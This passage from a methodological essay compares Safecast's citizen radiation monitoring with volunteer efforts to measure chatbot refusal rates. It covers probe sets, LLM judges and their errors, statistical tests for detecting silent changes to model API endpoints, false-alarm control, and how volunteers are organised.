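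The specialists' main complaint about the hardware concerns this factor. They call the Nano's calibration "not very well documented" and do not know how Safecast determined 334 or which orientation it assumes. The factor also confused users. Jan Helebrant of the Czech National Radiation Protection Institute, who was working on mapping software for the Nano's logs, asked about it in a Safecast forum thread, *How does API calculate the dose rates?* (Helebrant, 2017). He quoted documentation that gave the factor as 350, and a Safecast member replied that, as far as he remembered, it was 334.

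Helebrant's log included a reading of 29 counts per minute, which converts to 0.083 µSv/h when divided by 350 and 0.087 when divided by 334. The difference of about 5% is small compared with the counting error for a single minute. But if somebody changed the factor halfway through a long series, every later reading would shift by 5%, and the radiation would appear to have changed. Recalculating the whole series from the stored counts with one factor removes the jump.

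In the same log, the meter registered 98 counts in one five-second interval and between 0 and 6 in the intervals around it. Helebrant's software used the running total for the last minute, which came to 120 counts, and showed about 0.34 µSv/h for the next minute. Safecast's database had begun multiplying the five-second count by 12, and it showed a single point at 3.53 µSv/h, a maximum ten times higher. The burst may not have been radiation at all, since these detectors occasionally produce high counts that chance cannot explain. A reader with only the converted figures could not have noticed this. Because the counts were stored, researchers could also propose recalibrating Safecast's data against government surveys, which a later section discusses.

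### The person holding the meter

Kuča, Helebrant and Bossew (2021), in *Safecast – a Citizen Science initiative for ambient dose rate mapping*, argued that the way volunteers handle the meter adds more uncertainty than the meter itself and is harder to fix. The three, who worked for the Czech and German radiation protection authorities, were running experiments in which they deliberately misused the device to see how much the readings changed. They listed several things that change the conversion factor, including the height above the ground, the angle of the detector, and shielding by a car or a human body.

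Safecast says in its calibration statement that human error usually causes more inaccuracy than small differences in hardware, and it treats training as one of its most important activities. But the log doesn't show what the volunteer did. Morosh and colleagues noted that most volunteer networks give no exact measurement procedure and offer no way to describe one, so a later user can't tell whether a meter was at the recommended height or next to a wall.

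Volunteers who test a model through an API can record their test conditions more easily than volunteers who measure radiation, because nearly everything that corresponds to a detector's height and angle is text that a program can save. Conditions are harder to record in chatbot apps, where a volunteer who pastes in prompts may forget that the app's memory is switched on.

### Prompts, settings and records

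The AI counterpart of the kit starts with the probe set, a list of prompts in which each prompt has a permanent number and the whole list has a version number. If the patients' group rewords one of its medical questions, even to correct a spelling mistake, it should issue a new version and run both versions for a while. Otherwise, testers could mistake a jump in the refusal rate caused by the new wording for a change in the model. Versioning ensures that everyone asks the same questions, though these may not be the ones patients ask.

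Every prompt should start a new conversation, with the same system prompt (or none), the same limit on reply length, and the same settings for web search and reasoning. If volunteers want to know what users experience, they should keep the default temperature and accept more scatter in the results. A temperature of zero makes answers more repeatable, but it can hide changes. Suppose a model used to refuse a certain question 10% of the time and now refuses it 40% of the time. At zero, it might answer the question on both dates.

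The network also needs a shared program that sends the prompts and stores the full text of every reply, along with the time, the settings, the model name the API returned and any error message. The Nano's automatic log does the same job for radiation readings. Volunteers testing a chatbot could use a form to record the account type, the app version and whether memory was off. They will sometimes fill it in wrongly, as radiation volunteers sometimes hold a meter at the wrong height.

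Finally, the volunteers should run the whole probe set at least twice in quick succession before comparing results from different dates. If the refusal rate is 14% in the morning and 17% in the afternoon, a three-point rise by next month is not enough evidence that the model has changed. Differences between runs reflect variation in both the model's answers and the scoring. Scoring the same stored answers again measures the variation from scoring alone.

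### Using an AI model as the judge

Somebody then has to decide which replies are refusals. People can do this for 40 replies, but several hundred a month would exhaust most volunteers, so a network would probably have a language model label the replies using the written rule. This judge model then becomes part of the instrument, much like the conversion factor in a radiation meter.

Changing the judge can change the score even when the answers stay the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judges of different sizes from the Qwen3 family of open-weight models on fixed pairs of answers. On 419 pairs designed to be tricky, the smallest model picked the right answer 46% of the time, the next size up 62% and the largest 68%. Replacing a judge partway through a series is like changing a Geiger counter's conversion factor from 334 to 350, except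 that the error can be much larger and won't be the same for every reading.

Volunteers can keep the judge the same by choosing an open-weight model, saving the model file and the exact instructions, and running it on their own machines. A judge run by a company is riskier because the model behind its name can change. For its main runs, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used a judge called Jev through the alias jev-latest, without logging which version replied. A separate check on the same day did log the version, and all 2,250 requests had gone to jev-1.13.0. That is good evidence of which version was in use that day, but a network that used an alias for a year without logging versions could easily end up with several judges under one name.

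A judge model can give different verdicts on the same answer even when the model is frozen. In that check, Jev judged five times whether answers from a set called RiceChem met given criteria. About 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, all in borderline cases where Jev had put the probability close to 50%. Another judge, Luna, gave the same verdict in a second round on 71 of 82 items. The researchers bypassed the cache of earlier responses for that round. Otherwise, they might have got the first answers back and concluded that Luna was perfectly consistent.

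Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found more variation. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same pair, although the median was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other. For a few pairs, the verdicts split almost evenly. The test was deliberately hard, because both answers in each pair were good. Yagubyan also shuffled their order between trials, so some of the apparent randomness may be a preference for whichever answer came first. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but didn't remove it. Recognising a refusal is usually easier than choosing between two good answers, so the patients' group should expect a rate closer to Jev's 3%, but it would have to check.

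Errors of this size matter most when models differ only slightly. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used GPT-4o-mini to score 200 items per task ten times each. The resulting uncertainty was small enough to separate good models from bad ones, but about as large as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote has limited benefit. Yagubyan needed 11 votes on average to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50, but that majority is only the judge's usual answer and may be wrong. Yang and colleagues compared repeated votes with the correct answers and found that a judge tended to repeat its mistakes. For the Qwen3 judges, the correlation between errors was at least 0.94 on the tricky pairs. With the smallest model, five votes instead of one raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. *Reliability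 without Validity* (2026), which covers 541,000 judgments by 21 models, also reports that judges with very repeatable verdicts often had a severe bias towards an answer's position.

A refusal test can avoid position bias by showing the judge one reply at a time. Length bias is harder to avoid. When Yang and colleagues added harmless padding to answers, it swayed the smallest Qwen3 judge in 55% of cases and MiniMax's judges in roughly 13%. Companies often change the length of their models' replies, so a judge that is sensitive to length could mistake a change in style for a change in behaviour.

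### Checking the judge against people

Volunteers can measure these errors by labelling some replies themselves. Two people should label each reply separately, without knowing its date or which model wrote it, and settle any disagreements under the written rule. Then the judge labels the same replies. Let r be the true refusal rate according to the human labels, s the share of refusals that the judge recognises, and f the share of other replies that it wrongly calls refusals. The rate that the judge reports will be about

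reported rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

Suppose that s is 95% and f is 5%, which sounds like a good judge. A true rate of 10% then comes out as 14%, mostly because the judge mislabels a few of the many ordinary replies. This resembles the noise that a Geiger counter adds to every reading. A true rate of 15% comes out as 18.5%, so a five-point rise shrinks to 4.5 points. The volunteers can reverse the calculation:

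r = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

They need enough refusals and non-refusals to do this. If 10% of replies are refusals, a random sample of 300 would contain only about 30, which is too few to estimate s well, so they should deliberately add more refusals.

The correction can also become unreliable when the chatbot's style changes. A judge checked against blunt refusals may miss the polite, evasive ones that a new version of the chatbot produces, just as a Geiger counter calibrated on caesium misreads radiation of a different energy. The volunteers would have to label a fresh sample whenever the style of the replies changed noticeably, and ideally for every reading.

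They should save the judge's full output as well as its verdicts. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate before deciding, and accuracy seemed to rise by about 30 percentage points when the weakest judge debated with a strong one. But their program saved only the verdicts, and it recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a judge's first response. Nobody could tell afterwards how often this had happened, so the researchers didn't credit the debate with the improvement. The 98 counts in Helebrant's log were easier to investigate because the meter had saved them.

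### A reference model instead of a radioactive source

Technicians calibrate Geiger counters with caesium-137, which loses half its activity every 30 years, and laboratories can trace the dose rate from a source to a national standard. The German laboratory in the study by Morosh and colleagues could also simulate an accident. The meters stood in a circle in a meadow, around a machine that moved sources in and out of shielding to imitate a passing radioactive cloud.

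The nearest thing to a source for AI is an open-weight model that volunteers run themselves. The network would pick one small enough for an ordinary computer and publish the hash of its file, so that every volunteer could confirm that they had the same weights. It would also fix the software version and settings. At each reading, the volunteers would send the probe set to this local model as well as to the commercial endpoint. They would also have the judge score a stored set of old replies again. Together, the three results help to locate a change:

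| Stored replies | Local model | Commercial endpoint | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score changed | Any result | Any result | The judge or scoring program changed |
| Same score | Score changed | Any result | The volunteers' software, settings or hardware changed |
| Same score | Same score | Score changed | The endpoint changed |

"Same" here means within the usual scatter. Identical files can still produce slightly different text on different computers because of rounding, so volunteers should compare scores rather than exact wording. The third row isn't conclusive, since a fault in the connection or the volunteer's account would also affect only the commercial endpoint.

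Volunteers could also rehearse detecting a change, as the German laboratory did. They could instruct the local model, in its system prompt, to decline questions about doses of medicine, then see whether colleagues who didn't know about the instruction noticed a rise in refusals. If the test missed a change that large, it would need more prompts or a better judge before anyone relied on it.

But a local model can only show whether the test is steady. It doesn't have the commercial service's filters or hidden instructions, and it has no true refusal rate for the test to match. A physicist on another continent can independently produce a dose rate of 10 µSv/h, but a model can be made to refuse 10% of medical questions only for a particular list of questions and a particular rule for counting refusals. Kaplan's models, trained on a known share of harmful advice, probably come closest to a reference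 standard, but the experiment still had to find out how that training affected their behaviour.

Volunteers can therefore report that one service refused more often than another on the same test, or more often than it did in January, but they can't say that a refusal rate of 25% is accurate to within 15%, as Safecast can for a dose rate.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

A steady test can still miss a change if it uses too few prompts. Suppose that volunteers want to tell a refusal rate of 10% from one of 15%. They accept a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of independent prompts they need in each period is about

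n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% chance of detecting a real change. With these rates, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 682. A slightly more exact version gives 686, so volunteers should plan for roughly 690 prompts in each period.

The number of prompts needed depends heavily on the size of the change. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes only about 200 prompts, but detecting a rise from 10% to 12% takes more than 3,800. Judge errors also increase the number. With the judge described above, the volunteers would be comparing 14% with 18.5% and would need about 1,050 prompts instead of 690.

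It is no use asking a few questions many times to reach these totals. If a model refuses a question once, it will probably refuse it again, so the second answer adds little. With m answers to each question and a correlation of ρ between them, N answers are worth about

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. The patients' group collected 200 replies by asking 40 questions five times each. If the correlation were 0.5, those would be worth only 67 independent replies, whereas the group needs about 250 in each period to detect a rise from 15% to 25%. It would do better to write more questions, and patients presumably have plenty.

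Using the same probe set on both dates can further reduce the number of prompts needed, because volunteers can compare the answers prompt by prompt. Suppose that between January and March the model starts refusing 6% of the prompts and stops refusing another 1%. The overall refusal rate rises by five points, but nearly all the prompts give the same result as before, and about 220 prompts are enough to detect the change. If the model's refusals are so erratic that its January answer to a prompt doesn't help predict its March answer, volunteers again need about 690. The back-to-back runs will show which case applies. All these figures are for a single comparison between two dates, and a network that tests every week will have many more chances of a false alarm.

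## Detecting when a model has changed

Safecast volunteers who drive around with a bGeigie find out where radiation levels differ, but months may pass before anybody returns to the same street. To find out when the level at one place changes, Safecast installs a sensor there and leaves it running. In June 2017 the database held more than 70 million readings, and according to Brown and colleagues, more than 6 million came from fixed sensors.

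Volunteers could test AI models in the same two ways they measure radiation, with mobile surveys and fixed sensors. They could survey many models by comparing refusal rates at a dozen services, or monitor one by sending the same prompts to its endpoint every hour. Hourly testing is cheap and easy to automate, but it involves so many tests that some will produce false alarms by chance.

### Safecast's fixed sensors

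Safecast launched a fixed network called Pointcast in March 2015, after an earlier one of about 300 sensors. By August 2017, Pointcast had 45 units, 16 of them in Fukushima Prefecture. As Safecast's *Pointcast Rollout, Part 1* explains, each unit has an outdoor sensor connected by cable to a communication box, which is usually indoors. The unit counts constantly, uploads the counts every five minutes and keeps a copy on a memory card.

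Each sensor needed power, an internet connection and a host. Few of the available sites in the evacuated zone had wired internet, so Safecast switched mostly to the mobile phone network. It installed a sensor only where somebody had asked for one. Some hosts were evacuees who wanted to follow the radiation at their empty homes and check what the government said about it. Each sensor cost more than a bGeigie Nano, and the Shuttleworth Foundation paid for a large share of the system.

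An experienced Safecast member also had to help with each installation, which slowed the network's growth. Safecast therefore developed the Solarcast, which has a solar panel and can run for over ten days without sun. Safecast's *solarcast nano installed in okuma* reports that volunteers attached a smaller version to a fence 2 km from the Fukushima Daiichi plant in about 20 minutes, after prefectural officials helped them get permission. The device measured 5.5 µSv/h there, compared with 0.1 at its previous location in Yokohama. A later solar-powered model is in use in Ukraine, where donors have paid for the first 25 of a planned 100 sensors, according to *Safecast and SaveDnipro Celebrate 25 Radiation Sensors Deployed in Ukraine*.

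Fixed sensors add the problem of deciding what counts as a change. Rain causes natural spikes by washing radon's decay products out of the air. Each Pointcast unit therefore has two Geiger tubes, one that registers only gamma rays and one that also registers alpha and beta particles. The two should normally give similar readings, and Safecast expected a gap between them to help distinguish a radioactive release from ordinary variation. Anyone who noticed something odd could ask about it in a comment field on the sensor's page.

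Sensors also break. In 2020, volunteers from the data science charity DataKind wrote software to check the records of 36 Solarcasts. *Improving Environmental Sensor Data Monitoring by Detecting Anomalies* describes rules that flag repeated timestamps, gaps of more than two days, and readings too far from the recent median (three standard deviations, in its example). Nobody had labelled past readings as sound or faulty, so the volunteers couldn't calculate how often the rules were right. They preferred false alerts to missing a broken sensor. They also found two critical bugs in how the devices kept time.

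That choice was sensible because a false alert only meant somebody checked a sensor for no reason. A public report that a company has changed its model needs a stricter rule.

### Comparing samples of answers

The AI counterpart of a fixed sensor needs only a computer program, an account and money for the requests. The DailyBench project ran a standard set of test questions on five models four times a day, and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. To reduce the cost, most newer methods try to detect change with fewer or shorter answers.

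Independent monitors can test whether an endpoint's behavior is stable over time. They can also test whether it behaves like the version served by the model's developer, which Project VAIL's *Introducing Stability Arena and The Seven Metrics of Model Hosting* calls fidelity. An endpoint that has run with the wrong settings since its first day would be perfectly stable but have low fidelity.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that can be used for both. The tester collects one sample of answers from the endpoint and another from a reference, which may be the published weights on the tester's own machine or the same endpoint at an earlier date. The test then asks whether both samples could have come from the same distribution. It measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by lining them up and counting the positions where they have the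 same character. The distance between samples A and B is

distance = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

If two answers from the same sample match at 20 positions on average, and an answer from A matches one from B at an average of 14, the distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If the samples come from the same distribution, the distance should be close to zero.

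To find out whether 12 is large, the tester can mix the answers together, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The share of random splits with a distance of at least 12 is the p-value. If only three splits in 1,000 reach 12, the p-value is 0.003, and chance is an unlikely explanation. This procedure, called a permutation test, measures the natural scatter in the answers without an equivalent of the square-root rule.

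In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting changes such as lower numerical precision or a hidden watermark. It was much less likely to detect a reduction from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. Although the prompts asked the model to continue a paragraph from Wikipedia, the test could also detect extra training on computer code. A monitoring network may therefore detect a change without prompts on the subject affected.

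Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies in the summer of 2024, all offering Meta's Llama models. They flagged 11 as different from Meta's published weights, even though an endpoint could pass by matching those weights at either of two common precisions. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per endpoint, they would expect fewer than one false alarm across all 31. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, while all those at Azure, DeepInfra and Together AI passed. The paper discloses that co-author Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The researchers released their code so that others could repeat the test, and each audit cost less than $1.

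The main obstacle for volunteers is running a reference copy of the model to compare with the deployed one. Few people can run a 70-billion-parameter model at home, and nobody outside the company can run a closed one. Testing every hour also gets expensive. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test that needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint but typically compares it with 100 from a local copy, so most of the computation happens on the volunteers' own machines.

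Leshin and colleagues use a similar distance to compare behavioural fingerprints, each of which takes 800 requests. Their system converts every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. For each prompt, it then calculates the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between old and new answers, minus both the average distance among the old answers and the average distance among the new ones. Finally, it adds up the results for all the prompts. Anyone with API access can do this, and the same prompts work for every model.

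A third option uses even simpler questions. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they choose each option, so the mix of choices helps identify them. The test compares the endpoint's mix with that of a trusted endpoint on each of five prompts, then combines the five p-values, giving most weight to the smallest. With 250 requests, costing an estimated 0.3 to 4.8 cents, it usually detected when one of 16 models had replaced another.

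These methods need only the text of the answers, so volunteers could in principle use them on a chatbot. Fifty people could each paste in five multiple-choice questions, in new conversations with memory switched off. But they might not all get the same version of the chatbot, and they would need to repeat the test several times to learn how much the results vary when the model hasn't changed.

### Tracking the probability of one token

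An answer shows which token the software picked, but not how probable the other tokens were. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the most likely tokens' probabilities, called log probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these to detect changes from a single token of output, with just the letter "x" as the prompt.

Log probabilities fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the method averages several readings from each period. The test statistic is

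S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

A permutation test can then show whether S is larger than chance would explain. This method is very sensitive to small changes. In the earlier example, two tokens had probabilities of 73% and 27%. If an update raises the first token's score from 2 to 2.2, the probabilities become 77% and 23%. The log probabilities shift by 0.05 and 0.15, so S is 0.10, which a few readings can reveal if the usual fluctuations are much smaller. A volunteer who could see only the chosen tokens would need about 2,100 answers in each period to detect the same shift, according to the formula in the previous section.

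In laboratory tests on open-weight models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. However, the method works only on endpoints that return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and only 164 (23%) returned them.

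The method can also miss changes that appear later in an answer, such as a setting that makes replies end sooner. A filter that acts only on medical questions would presumably not change the response to "x", so the patients' group could see a steady signal while the service refused more of its members' questions.

Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. They did not follow every endpoint for the whole period, so the total observation time was 42.8 endpoint-years, giving a rate of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. The rate was 2.2 for Fireworks and zero for OpenAI, but a few months of data on a few endpoints per provider is not enough to rank them reliably.

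Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served such models, but that seems to be only part of the explanation, because OpenAI, xAI and Azure accounted for about a quarter of the observation time and only three of the changes. People often choose open-weight models because the published weights can't change, but when another company runs the model for them, they have no assurance that it will stay the same.

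The researchers had asked some providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Nobody outside the providers therefore knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real.

### Using prompts with nearly tied answers

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheap method that needs only text. The method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's top choice.

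A border input is very sensitive to changes in the model when the temperature is close to zero. Suppose two tokens both have a score of 2, so the software picks each half the time. A small update then raises one score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to only 51%. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99%. If the scores had been 2 and 1 instead, the software at 0.01 would have picked the first token every time before and after the update, so a tester would not have detected the change.

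Chauvin and colleagues find border inputs by sending very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Rounding and small variations on the servers make exact ties fairly common, though in theory they should almost never happen. The researchers then send each of five border inputs 50 times to establish the normal mix of answers. Each later check takes only 15 requests, three for each prompt.

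The test statistic is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each answer. If a prompt used to give "A" half the time and "B" half the time, and now always gives "A", the distance is (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5. Even if the model hasn't changed, three answers to such a prompt will all match a quarter of the time by chance, so one prompt isn't enough. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about 0.1%.

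In laboratory tests, B3IT was about 30 times cheaper than the best text-only alternative. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year, compared with $67 for a version of Model Equality Testing that was almost as accurate. The researchers also tested 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one border input on roughly three-quarters of them. They left out expensive endpoints, so this sample gives little evidence about the most powerful commercial models.

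In the actual monitoring, which was smaller, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints from an earlier list once a day for 23 days and identified lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public change log confirms one of these. In January 2026 the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Eight changes in that time is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the token-probability study. The two studies used different endpoints, dates and rules for counting a change, so the higher rate doesn't show that providers now change their models more often.

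B3IT requires control over the temperature, which chatbot apps don't usually offer. It also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see the first token. Border inputs are specific to a model, so volunteers may have to find new ones after each change. Fingerprints avoid this, but they need far more requests.

### False alarms in repeated testing

A test with a 0.1% false-alarm rate sounds safe. But a network that tests 189 endpoints every hour for 120 days carries out

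189 × 24 × 120 = 544,320 tests

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per test should produce about 544 false alarms even if no provider changes anything. The token-probability study had less data, about 375,000 hours, but the same rate would have produced about 375 false alarms, ten times the number of changes the study reported. Tests that share data tend to raise false alarms together, so the alarms would cluster, but there would still be far too many to investigate.

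The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. To have at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in 544,320 tests, a network could divide 5% by the number of tests and report a change only if the p-value is below about one in 11 million. Gao and colleagues used this method, called a Bonferroni correction, when they tested the same endpoint with three sets of prompts. It is awkward here because a permutation test with 1,000 random splits can't measure a p-value that small.

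Chauvin and colleagues used a practical rule instead. Every hour they compared the latest 24 readings with the previous 24. They reported a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint and greater than 1.0, meaning that a typical token's probability had changed by a factor of about 2.7. The update in the example above, where S was 0.10, would not have counted. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning in the laboratory, but this rule would ignore many such small changes, so the 37 reported changes probably leave out some real ones.

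The rule also affects comparisons between providers. It accounts for each endpoint's usual variation, so an endpoint that is always erratic may rarely set off an alarm. The fingerprint system recorded a change at nearly every reading of DeepInfra's Kimi K2 endpoint. Two monitors with different rules could therefore rank the same providers very differently, so volunteers should publish their rule along with the number of alarms.

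Testing less often helps too. Daily tests would reduce the expected number of false alarms to about 23, though the network might notice a change up to a day later. The network could also count only changes that last. The B3IT study required the distance to stay below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. This rule excludes most chance results, but also any fault that the provider fixes within three days.

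The best use of a network is probably to have a second volunteer check each alarm. The second volunteer uses a separate account to collect new answers and runs the same test. If this test also has a 0.1% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent of the first, the 544 false alarms fall to about 0.5. Reanalysing the first volunteer's answers doesn't confirm the alarm, because any fluke in them will still be there.

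The second volunteer's errors may not be fully independent of the first's, since both use the same program and may be affected by the same bugs. Running the local reference model at the same time would help detect those bugs. A second test can also miss a real change. If each test independently has an 80% chance of detecting it, both will do so only 64% of the time. The provider may also have changed only some of its servers, so a failure to confirm the change doesn't prove that the first volunteer was wrong.

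### Tests that allow checking at any time

Volunteers will want to check results as they come in, but this makes ordinary p-values unreliable. Somebody who checks every day and stops at the first p-value below 5% will eventually find one, even if nothing has changed. Sequential tests allow for repeated checking. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes such monitoring in terms of an alarm time, when the rule reports a change. It notes that the readings can be any score that testers record over time, so volunteers could track either a refusal rate or a token probability.

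Leshin and colleagues use sequential tests based on e-values. An e-value is a measure of evidence that can't be negative and averages no more than 1 if nothing has changed. It works like a bet that the model has changed. A volunteer starts with $1 and stakes everything on each reading, at odds that are fair if there has been no change. If the model hasn't changed, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however many times the volunteer checks. Reaching $20 is therefore evidence of a change, though not proof.

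One standard way to turn a p-value into an e-value is

e = 1 / (2√p)

Suppose three readings in a row have p-values of 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01. Their e-values are 2.5, 1.67 and 5, and multiplying them gives about 20.8, enough for an alarm at a threshold of 20. A reading with a p-value of 0.5 has an e-value of 0.71, so uneventful readings reduce the product. Two volunteers who collect separate samples can also multiply their e-values to combine evidence that would be too weak on its own.

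The threshold limits false alarms across the whole series of tests, not in each test separately. With 189 endpoints and a threshold of 20, a network should expect no more than about nine false alarms, whether it tests daily or hourly, and no matter how long it continues.

| Rule for 189 endpoints over 120 days | Expected false alarms if nothing changes |
|---|---|
| Hourly tests, 0.1% error rate | 544 |
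| Daily tests, 0.1% error rate | 23 |
| Hourly tests, each alarm confirmed by an independent test | 0.5 |
| E-values, threshold of 20 | 9 at most |
| E-values, threshold of 1,000 | 0.2 at most |

The guarantee requires each p-value to be valid whatever the earlier ones were, and this assumption is easy to break. Leshin and colleagues compare every new fingerprint with the same baseline, so if that baseline is unusual, all the later fingerprints may seem to have changed. Volunteers can reduce this risk by collecting a larger baseline sample.

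Sequential tests can also be slow to detect small changes. In the trials by Leshin and colleagues, a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 set off an alarm only after 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests. Detection can take even longer after a long quiet period, because the volunteer's total shrinks. Ten readings with p-values of 0.5 would reduce the starting dollar to about three cents, which would then have to grow 640-fold to reach $20. Some methods avoid this by resetting the total to the starting amount whenever it falls below that amount. They react faster, but they limit the average rate of false alarms, not the chance of ever having one.

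### What to do after an alarm

A detected change does not show whether a service has become better, worse or less safe. Together AI redirected requests for its Mistral model to a newer model twice as large, which many users may have preferred. In the token-probability study, one alarm at the host Chutes probably came from a change in how the software displayed tokens, since the probabilities had stayed the same.

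A large distance isn't a reliable sign of a large change in quality either. Gao and colleagues compared the distances between Llama endpoints with the differences in their scores on programming problems, and found that distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the score differences. Some pairs with nearly equal scores were far apart because they failed in different ways, one producing faulty code and the other gibberish.

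An alarm doesn't identify its cause. Miao and colleagues found that changing a model's settings could set off their test even though the model was the same. Other tests are less sensitive to settings. One described in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a replacement model 78% of the time but a slightly different temperature only 8% of the time. Such a test is useful for catching a host that serves a cheaper model than it advertises, but less useful to volunteers who want to know about any change that users might notice. Abraham and Bucknall point out that outsiders can't directly tell a change in a closed model from a change in the software around it. The provider may also have announced the change, so an alarm doesn't prove that there was a silent update.

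Volunteers can use a cheap test to decide when to run an expensive one. Suppose the patients' group checks its chatbot's underlying model through the API every day, at a cost of a few dollars a year. After a confirmed alarm, members would run their medical questions in the chatbot again and compare the refusal rate with that of the previous run. Even without an alarm, they should run the questions once a month in case the chatbot has changed but the API hasn't.

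## Organising volunteers and judging the data they send

One person with a computer can check an API every hour, but asking a chatbot medical questions every month takes many volunteers, because the answers may depend on whose account is used. The organisers then have to judge data from people they have never met, as Safecast has done since 2011.

### Who takes Safecast's readings

In 2017 Safecast had more than 1,000 upload accounts, according to Brown and colleagues. Of these, 49 held more than 100,000 readings each, including 12 with more than a million each. Those 49 accounts therefore held at least 15.7 million readings, or about 22% of the 70 million in the database that June. The true share is probably much higher, since an account can hold far more readings than the threshold it passed.

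Volunteers share accounts and meters, so one account may represent several people. Safecast doesn't count its volunteers, though it roughly estimated that 3,000 people had contributed. In *Large backlog*, a 2019 thread on Safecast's forum, Jan Helebrant wrote that his Czech group had about 50 bGeigies and uploaded all their data through one account. A later thread, *Can I distinguish devices by number in API search?*, mentions Czech meters numbered from 0001 to 1000. Some of the busiest accounts may therefore represent dozens of people.

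A volunteer who sends a million readings probably knows the equipment well, because a car that logs every five seconds needs nearly 1,400 hours to produce that many. But if a network relies on a few such volunteers, its map reflects where they drive. By 2017 volunteers had measured almost all of Japan's major roads and had sent data from more than 80 countries, yet Safecast had seen little activity in Russia or mainland China.

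Errors also become concentrated. If a volunteer mounts the meter badly, every reading on that volunteer's routes may be too low, and more driving won't average the error out. If the volunteer moves away, there may be nobody to replace them. For *Science by, with and for citizens* (2020), Kenens, Van Oudheusden and colleagues visited 14 Japanese groups that measure radiation. Some had more than nine active members, while initiatives in Fukushima city and Sendai each revolved around one person.

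### Where volunteers choose to measure

Safecast's volunteers measure the places they care about. In *'Citizen scientists' track radiation seven years after Fukushima*, an AFP report (Hussein, 2018), co-founder Pieter Franken says they choose their schools, workplaces and houses. One volunteer, the priest Sadamaru Okano, sent his family away from Fukushima after the accident and brought them back a year later, after decontamination work and on the basis of his own readings. For that decision, a reading from his own temple was more useful than any average for the prefecture.

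The same choices make the data a poor sample of the region. Volunteers take far more readings on roads than in forests, and rain may have washed caesium off the roads but left it in the trees. Averaging all the readings in a town gives roughly the average along the volunteers' routes, weighted by the time spent on each.

Safecast has sometimes planned where to measure instead of leaving the choice to volunteers. Under its Street-by-Street programme, which began in 2012, it worked with local governments to measure whole cities road by road, starting with Minamisoma, Koriyama and Tamura. Japan Post carried some of the meters. Such planning fills gaps that volunteers leave, but it requires partners willing to drive down streets that nobody has asked about.

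### How Safecast checks a log

Quality control begins with training. Safecast runs workshops where people build a meter and learn to use it. One in Trieste, Italy, in March 2017 led to readings from countries in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East that nobody in the network had surveyed before. A written protocol should then keep everyone's method the same, but Kuča and colleagues warn that volunteers don't always follow it.

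Safecast's software first checks the data itself when a volunteer uploads a log. Villa (2019), in *Old submitted logs waiting for approval*, listed the warnings it had attached to logs of several trips through Italy. One log had 827 invalid GPS positions, because the receiver had lost its signal halfway along a motorway. Another had a "possible radiological anomaly" of 0.93 µSv/h in Orvieto, a town built partly of naturally radioactive stone. The Orvieto reading was correct and rather interesting, but software that automatically deleted outliers would have removed it.

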